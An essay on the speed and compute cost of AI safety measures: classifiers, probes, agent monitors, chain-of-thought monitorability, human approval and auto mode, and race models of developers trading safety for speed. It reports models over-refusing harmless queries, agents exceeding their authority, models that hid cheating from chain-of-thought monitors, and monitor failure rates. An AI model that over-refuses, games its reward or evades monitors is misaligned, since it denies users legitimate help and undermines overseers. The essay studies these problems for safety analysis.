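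The fourth design replaces the small filter with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Because the probe adds almost no computation and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic, the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving in the table. This design used the least computation and was also the one that testers found hardest to defeat, so Anthropic shifted the trade-off curve instead of moving along it.

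Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of computing on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same checks would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller, cheaper model. The summary also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the first paper. Refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation in the table. The final system also refused more queries than the third design.

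*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of checking in stages to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the candidates and left only the doubtful ones for heavier computation. Google DeepMind now uses probes in its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that compares how the large developers screen their traffic.

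### When a refusal costs more than a delay

At Anthropic's final rate, a million queries would produce about 500 refusals, which is negligible for most customers. A user who is refused can rephrase the question, but a system that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. The user then gets no answer, which is better described as a loss of performance than a loss of speed. Refusals would mainly affect speed if every attempt had an independent chance r of refusal, because the user would then need an average of 1/(1 − r) attempts, barely more than one.

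Refusals are also concentrated among certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening designs for biological material, reports a test in which three Claude models were asked to assess biological sequences, some of which came from toxins.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
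| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would find that it refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused about a sixth as many harmless sequences and refused toxins at a similar rate (the uncertainty intervals overlap). So a developer can avoid many of the unnecessary refusals without giving up most of the caution. Haiku 4.5 almost never refused, and it refused none of the toxin sequences. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognised a hazard, since a model may refuse without assessing the sequence.

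### Monitoring what agents do

Anthropic's filters screen for a few dangerous subjects. Misaligned behaviour is harder to detect, because an agent that deletes the wrong files or exceeds its authority may do so with ordinary commands during ordinary work. Monitoring for it also takes much more computing. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it extended the requirement to all tool use by the more capable GPT-6 Astra.

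A flag from the monitor can also cause delays. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research staff, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The pauses matter little if flags are rare, but would be a serious problem for a customer whose agent triggered one every day.

The company has since added similar monitoring to all tool use in Astra's public version, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI's earlier *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some launches, this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing, equivalent to adding 19% to the computing used for everything else. The accompanying *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that such reasoning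 can take a lot of time and computing. To reduce the computing needed, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out sensitive subjects for the slower model to review.

Monitors work better if they can read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but keeping that reasoning informative also lowers performance. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers trained models of different sizes and let each reason for different lengths of time. They measured how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated, from what the model wrote. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and lose only a little capability.

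The smaller model needs more computing to reach similar results, and it still performs slightly worse than the large model could with the same computing. OpenAI calls this penalty a monitorability tax. A smaller model produces each word faster but has to write more of them, and how much longer the user would wait is unknown because the researchers did not consider waiting time. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the differences.

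An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, used the same phrase for a tradeoff in training. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest can improve both its behaviour and its capability, but models put under too much of this pressure kept cheating and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A developer that wants to keep the reasoning informative may have to give up some of that improvement.

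Some forms of monitoring require extra computing only for the answers that someone decides to examine. For example, OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and reading the reasoning behind its replies, often revealed more than the original reasoning had.

### Waiting for a person

Software agents provide the clearest evidence on human approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them unread. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more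 carefully.

To test how often people stop dangerous commands when asked to approve them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 people to do programming work in a test environment. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Participants stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

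Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so programmers at work may do better than 13.6%. Even so, the result casts doubt on the 2 hours 40 minutes in the earlier example, which is based on 30 seconds of attention for each action. Someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds adds less than seven minutes to the hour, but hardly checks anything. A system that asks for approval of every action will therefore either be slow or, more probably, train its users to stop reading.

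The automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, applies selective checking to actions. Edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files go ahead unchecked. A fast filter approves or flags the rest, and a slower check reasons about only the flagged ones. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would be needlessly interrupted about once an hour instead of 17 times. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions by hand again.

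The second stage also made the system less safe. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the fast filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

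Whether auto mode makes work faster or slower depends on what it replaces. Among business customers who adopted it, users submitted about 25% more code changes than others, though keen programmers may have been more likely to adopt it. The safety check saved these users time because it replaced a slower one. But according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off, and any check adds time for those users. Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for the computing that the check uses, so they have less reason to turn it off.

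Developers can also confine an agent to an isolated environment where its mistakes do little damage. This removes most of the need for approvals, which saves time when the agent runs, but it adds development work because someone must configure the environment for each new ability. The isolation also breaks when the agent needs internet access.

### Should AI advise or act?

Under the most cautious form of human approval, the system takes no actions. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this as a safer design and called it "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

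In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that competition will eliminate systems that only advise. His first reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

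For the agent with 200 actions, this means that approvals take up a larger share of the total time as models become faster. If the agent's own work shrinks from an hour to six minutes, the approvals still take 100 minutes, so the job takes 106 minutes instead of 160. A tenfold improvement in the agent's speed therefore makes the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. A rival that uses the same faster agent but skips approvals finishes in six minutes, which makes it nearly 18 times as fast, up from 2.7 times before the improvement.

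Branwen adds that people eventually make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human judgment once improved on the machine's choices. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Overseers also get less practice, so they lose the skill they need to check the machine.

Branwen's second reason is that a system that can act should learn more than one that answers questions from a fixed set of data, because it can choose which data to examine, run experiments and decide how long to think. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent is never worse than an adviser. An agent can choose to only give advice, so it can match the adviser when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. Branwen acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Current agents have not fully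 learned this, which is why auto mode exists.

Developers have largely moved toward agents, as Branwen's essay predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion text to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that laboratories are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop this shift in places, but expects customers to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse".

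The argument is strong against systems that only advise or that need approval for every step, but much weaker against a system that acts freely within limits and asks about a few important decisions. With one approval per hundred actions, the faster agent finishes in seven minutes and its unsupervised competitor in six. The chess example also has limited relevance, because a chess program is given its aim, to win, whereas a programming agent has to find out what its user wants. People rejected 39% of plans, and the automatic check most often failed on questions of consent, so human judgment seems to add most in deciding what to do. Spending five minutes on a plan adds about 8% to an hour's work, far less than approving 200 separate actions.

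### When a check saves time

Mistakes also cost time. Suppose a check takes time t, an action is a damaging mistake with probability p, the check catches a share q of such mistakes, and each one takes time L to repair. On average the check saves time if

pqL > t

Suppose one action in a thousand is a damaging mistake, a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing every action then saves time only if the average mistake would take more than 16 hours 40 minutes to repair. If a screen limits review to 1% of actions without missing any mistakes, one reviewed action in ten is a mistake, and the threshold falls to ten minutes. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the thresholds are about 61 hours without the screen and 37 minutes with it.

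Reliability matters more in long tasks, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and after any run with a mistake the agent must start over. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes only 13% of runs correctly, so it needs about 7.5 attempts on average. If checking doubles the time for each step but cuts mistakes to 0.1%, the agent completes 82% of runs correctly. On average, it then succeeds in the time of about 2.4 unchecked runs, about three times as fast as without checks. The advantage shrinks if the agent can save its progress and return to the last good step.

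Practice seems to follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves three or four sessions running and checks on them occasionally. But when Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, he goes back to approving each review himself. These calculations include only the time the user would lose. A mistake that harms somebody else may take none of the user's time, so a check can be worthwhile for society and still slow the user down.

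How much speed a developer must give up therefore depends mainly on whether a filter that needs little computing can recognise a dangerous action. Anthropic's probe can do this for a few forbidden subjects in conversation. Its overhead is about 1%, far below the 10% that Leike feared might be prohibitive, so a developer who skips such filters gains almost no speed. Nobody has shown that a screen for misaligned behaviour by agents can run with as little overhead, and OpenAI's estimate of 20% is twice Leike's figure. The overhead may also rise with the next models. According to its system card, Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used as the comparison, so the same level of oversight may require more computing.

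## Why competing developers give up safety for speed

If monitoring an agent takes 20% as much computing as the agent's own work, a developer who drops the monitoring can spend that computing on a better product. The argument's second premise is that competing developers will do this. Researchers test the premise with formal models, in which they specify what each developer stands to gain or lose and calculate its best choice given what its rivals do. In these models, developers tend to cut safety when they are closely matched and care a lot about losing, while a developer with a large enough lead has much less reason to.

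### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams never finish, so their precautions make no difference.

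A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity" in the paper) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Abandoning all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that seldom changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on the precautions each team takes.

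### Two teams that hate to lose

In one case, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and no disaster happens, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its AI works nine times in ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its best choice is about 0.82. The rival's best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, and the first team's best reply to that is about 0.62.

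The teams stop cutting safety when both reach 0.5. A team that went down to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. Both teams choosing 0.5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Each team still wins half the time, as it did with complete safety, but now half of all races end in disaster. Both teams would be better off if they returned to complete safety together.

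For n teams the equilibrium is

s = µ / (en) if µ is less than en, and s = 1 otherwise.

Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). A team therefore takes fewer precautions when it minds losing more (higher e), when it has more rivals (higher n), or when skill counts for less (lower µ).

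### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
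| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they don't know their own capability. When two bitter rivals each know their own, a team with the maximum capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as it would without that knowledge, and every weaker team chooses a lower level.

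When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap in capability between the top two teams. Suppose their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, with e = 1. If the leader's safety is 0.2, the second team can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could win by cutting its own safety far enough, and would do so. The leader therefore settles at 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With e = 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.4, because the second team would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and a 20% chance of success is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

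This result about information may not hold generally. Jensen and colleagues cite a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Adding teams raises the risk everywhere in the table except where skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in that setting, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

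Adding competitors also increases the danger in more recent models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most intellectual work. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off.

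*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between AI laboratories. Two competing laboratories devote 11% of their computing to making models more capable, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The upward trend is more informative than the exact figures, because Gan chose the settings so that three laboratories would devote 50% and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The trend also depends partly on the model's assumptions. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, an extra rival can make the others slow down, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

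### What has to be true for the race to be dangerous

The 50% risk in the two-team example is the result of setting e = 1, not a forecast. At that value, a team considers a disaster no worse than coming second. A company that would do well in second place but would not survive a disaster has a much lower e. At e = 0.1, the risk falls to zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and to 10% when every team knows all of them. The risk is still 39% when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that raised its safety would let weaker rivals win, and those rivals take fewer precautions.

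The model also assumes that cutting safety always makes a developer usefully faster. Anthropic's filters use about 1% of computing, so dropping them is like reducing safety in a race with a very high µ, where even bitter rivals gain almost nothing by doing so. Dropping monitoring that uses 20% is more tempting. Competition therefore erodes a precaution less when its alignment tax is small.

Armstrong and colleagues make two further assumptions that leave the race worse than a commercial market has to be. They assume that only the first AI matters, so a better product that arrives a year later earns nothing, and that the teams choose once, with no law, customer or agreement to hold them back. But they leave out the danger from losing teams, which raises the total risk if those teams can also cause a disaster.

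### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

If developers cut safety because it reduces performance, researchers could try to make that loss smaller. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask why this might fail. They imagine a breakthrough that makes many AI systems safe with little loss of performance. Every company learns about it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

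In the model, each developer picks a point on the trade-off curve between safety and performance. A developer who accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided no disaster happens. The safety breakthrough lowers the risk at any given performance, but extra performance also adds less risk than before, so developers choose more of it. Economists call this risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. A racing AI developer has a stronger reason than a driver to take more risk, because extra performance also helps it beat its rivals.

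The simplest version is

risk = k × performance

where k is the risk that comes with each unit of performance. Suppose k is 1% and a developer chooses a performance of 10, so the risk is 10%. A breakthrough then halves k to 0.5%. If performance stays at 10, the risk falls to 5%. If the developer raises performance to 15, the risk is 7.5%, and at 20 it is back to 10%. At 25 it is 12.5%, higher than before the breakthrough. Halving k lowers the risk only if performance less than doubles.

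How much performance rises depends on what was limiting it. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, describes a performance boundary beyond which further gains are prohibitively expensive, however much risk the developer accepts. A developer at this boundary can't use a breakthrough to increase performance, so the entire benefit goes toward reducing risk.

Suppose the boundary is at 20 and the developer always accepts a 10% risk. When k falls from 1% to 0.5%, performance rises from 10 to 20 and the risk doesn't change. When k falls again, to 0.25%, performance can't rise past 20, so the risk drops to 5%. Small advances in safety may therefore not reduce the risk until enough of them accumulate.

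Careless developers benefit most from a breakthrough. They were already building the most capable system they could, so they can't respond by increasing performance further. Careful developers were holding back because of the danger, and a breakthrough gives them less reason to do so. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough might also lead to technologies that raise the limit on performance, in which case even careless developers would compensate a little.

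### When safety research raises the risk

Risk compensation can more than cancel a safety breakthrough, so that total risk rises. Modeling Cooperation considers this possible but very unlikely, since in its model the breakthrough must work at every level of performance and a particular formula must decide who wins. In an EA Forum post, *notes on risk compensation*, total risk rises more easily and with only one developer, so competition isn't necessary.

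In the post's model, a disaster is worth 0 to the developer and having no AI system at all is worth b. A system that works is worth b plus its performance p. The post uses a different formula for the chance of survival, but risk = k × performance gives the same pattern. The developer chooses p to make

(1 − kp)(p + b)

as large as possible. The best choice is p = 1/(2k) − b/2, provided that is above zero, and the resulting risk is 1/2 − kb/2. If b is zero, so that life without the system is as bad as a disaster, the risk is 50% whatever k is, and safety research has no effect on it. If b is positive, the risk rises as k falls. The table uses b = 10 and compares a developer who can raise performance without limit with one who can't go beyond 20.

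| Risk per unit of performance (k) | Performance, no limit | Risk, no limit | Performance, limit of 20 | Risk, limit of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 5 | 25% | 5 | 25% |
| 2.5% | 15 | 37.5% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 1.25% | 35 | 44% | 20 | 25% |
| 0.625% | 75 | 47% | 20 | 12.5% |

At first the system is so dangerous that nobody deploys it, so the risk is zero. Safety research then makes deployment worthwhile, and the risk rises. With the limit, it eventually falls. The post compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later safety work made each flight much safer, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly.

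The rise in risk can make sense to the developer, which judges the better system to be worth the danger. But it might be a mistake if the developer overestimates the breakthrough. For example, if the developer believes that k has halved and doubles performance in response, but k has fallen by only a third, the risk rises by a third.

The effect of safety research on AI depends on how much performance developers are giving up for safety. A commenter on the post argued that they were giving up almost none, so they had little performance to gain from safer methods and safety research was simply good. The post's author largely agreed about the systems of that time, but expected developers to hold back more once systems offered enormous benefits along with serious dangers. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are. This makes the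 most optimistic developer less likely to go ahead alone, so such research can help even when developers trade much of their added safety for performance.

According to the post, compensation will probably be partial in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond. It is also partial in Gan's race. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the three laboratories kept their speed. But they raise the share of computing they devote to capability from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain. The scenario is invented, but it shows that strong competition doesn't have to cancel all of a breakthrough's benefit.

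Researchers who worry about compensation can take it into account when choosing projects. According to the post, the best projects make a system safer when its developer was going to deploy it anyway, without also making a much more capable system safe enough to deploy.

### When computing becomes cheaper

Developers use the same resource, computing, to improve both safety and performance, so Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when both become cheaper. In their model, performance grows with the computing used for it, raised to a power β. Safety, measured as the odds that a developer causes no disaster, grows with the computing used for safety, raised to a power α. Because a more capable system may be harder to make safe, the model divides those odds by performance raised to a power θ, where a high θ means a large safety tax.

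Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a fall in the price of computing leads a developer to use four times as much for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2 to the power θ. If θ is 1, the odds don't change. If θ is 2, they halve, so odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of safety) become 2 to 1 (67%). If θ is 0.5, they improve by 41%.

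Developers can also change how they divide their computing, so Jensen and colleagues calculated the equilibria by computer. For two identical developers, more expensive computing increased safety only when θ exceeded α/β. They checked this at a finite number of settings and describe their claims as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

A tax on computing would therefore help if safety becomes much harder as systems improve, and would do harm if it doesn't. Canale's estimates of how safety effort grows with model size are relevant here, but they don't measure θ. The number of competitors may matter too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at their critical number of firms.

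### A large lead and a small one

Jensen and colleagues also let one developer buy computing more cheaply than its rival. With a large enough subsidy, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. The rival can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer can win easily and spend the rest of its computing on safety. This result holds only if the developer loses something in a disaster and the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also profits from each improvement in performance would have a reason to keep improving it after its rival has dropped out.

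A small lead can be less safe than no lead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the same research, explains that a developer who is slightly behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, widening the lead always improves safety because a losing team can't cause a disaster. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, any developer can cause one, so a rival that gives up safety to catch up is dangerous even if it loses.

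Subsidising the most careful developer is not always the best way to reduce risk. Suppose two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the more worried one is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but can be worse if they disagree less. If the developers differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. The careless developer sacrifices more safety under competitive pressure than the careful one does, so relieving the pressure on it can improve safety more.

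### A developer who can afford more safety

The safety-usefulness model from Redwood Research gives a more hopeful account of the effects of better technology. One version concerns a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that fully shares the concerns of safety researchers but is ahead of a less trustworthy competitor. If each further gain in capability is worth less to this developer than the last, anything that makes it stronger will lead it to put more into safety.

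Suppose the developer needs 24 more months at full speed, or 30 with precautions that slow it by 20%. With a 12-month lead over a rival working at full speed, it can take the precautions and still finish six months ahead, but with a three-month lead it would finish three months behind and might well skip the precautions. Better capability research could therefore make this developer safer by lengthening its lead. Redwood Research cautions that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking.

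In the model, risk compensation can also lower the total risk of catastrophe. One of the model's definitions of safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness is then the chance that nobody else causes one. Suppose, for illustration, that each risk starts at 10% and a breakthrough could halve the developer's own. The developer instead accepts 8% and uses the extra speed to reduce the risk from others to 6%. Its own system is less safe than it could have been, but the two risks add up to 14% instead of 15%. This result depends on the developer being more careful than its rivals, which each competitor may believe about itself.

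### When developers don't weigh costs this way

The safety-usefulness model can also describe a developer who cares less about safety, as long as the people pressing it for safety can choose what it does. Suppose some valuable employees threaten to quit, and the company will give up some usefulness to keep them. If the employees understand the risks, they will ask for the measures that reduce risk most for that loss of usefulness. They can then get more safety if better methods sacrifice less usefulness, or if they press harder and the company agrees to give up more. Employees can also see whether the company keeps its promises.

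When pressure comes from people who understand the risks less well, an inexpensive and effective safety method can go unused while a less effective one becomes standard because outsiders can easily check it. A company facing uninformed criticism from its staff will choose the cheapest way to satisfy the critics. Outside assessors have to concentrate on dangers they can explain to their audience, so the company will concentrate on the same ones. A law may require a particular precaution that legislators picked years earlier and lobbyists later weakened.

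A legal limit on the total risk that each company may impose would restore the incentive to find the most efficient precautions. Redwood Research's post calls such a limit implausible because its author expects companies to impose risks of AI takeover of around 10% or 20% a year. A government that believed those figures would take much more drastic action, and one that didn't would probably accept assessments that understated the risk. The post therefore recommends methods that work even if the company using them makes no sincere effort. It favours AI control partly for this reason. Control aims to prevent a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned, and the post argues that outsiders can test control methods more reliably than alignment itself.

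## How people and companies behave when speed competes with safety

In the race models, developers work out what their rivals will do and choose the best response. Real people may be more careful or more reckless. In a recent experiment, volunteers in a simplified AI race took risks more often after their rival had done so, although the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. AI companies have shortened safety tests and loosened their own rules under competitive pressure. In 2026, however, OpenAI stopped training runs and withheld a finished model, and it seems to have remained a leading developer.

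### Racing a stranger for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a technology company racing against one other player's company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous moves and progress. From the fifth round onward, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

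The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned one point each if both chose Safe and two each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the average earnings of different plans in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

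| Your plan | Rival's plan | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Playing Unsafe once can be worthwhile in all three groups. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, which makes playing Unsafe in every round a terrible plan, one Unsafe move against a rival who never makes any is worth 99 points, because it breaks the tie and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A higher maximum risk therefore mainly penalises people who play Unsafe many times.

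### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

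The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of the people in this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that accounted for nationality, age, sex, risk preference and the link between players in the same pair.

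Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for patterns they had not predicted, using 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Among players who had played Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe in that round. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the rival. If both members of a pair are inclined to take risks, each one's last move will predict the other's next move even if neither is reacting. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that allows for this by giving each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

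The effect of being ahead was also less clear than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was significant only when the analysis included the player's first move of the game. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, players with a larger lead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the prediction of some of the formal models that developers who fall behind cut safety to catch up.

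Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies to see which would spread if people copied whatever earned more. One strategy always chose Safe and another always chose Unsafe. The other two copied the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players copied success reliably, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. Copying the rival did best at 60% and 90%, starting with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%.

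However, the simulation matched the volunteers' behavior best when its players barely responded to earnings. In that version, a player comparing strategies had only a 62% chance of adopting one that earned 50 points more, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The volunteers may have been confused, uninterested in such small sums, or motivated by something other than points.

### What a small game leaves out

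Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often if they had played alone, because it paid more in every round. A useful follow-up would give some players the same choices and risks without a rival.

The participants also had little in common with companies. They were strangers who played in pairs for twenty minutes, never met again, and received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. They had no employees who might resign, no customers and no regulator, and they could not make an agreement. A company's decision passes through many people, including some whose job is to object to it.

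In the game, the losses from a risk also fall only on the person who took it. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. If the losses had fallen on a third person instead, volunteers might have been more careful, or they might have worried less because their own winnings were safe. For these reasons, the experiment is better evidence about how people react to a rival's last move than about how often a company would choose speed over safety.

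### Shorter tests

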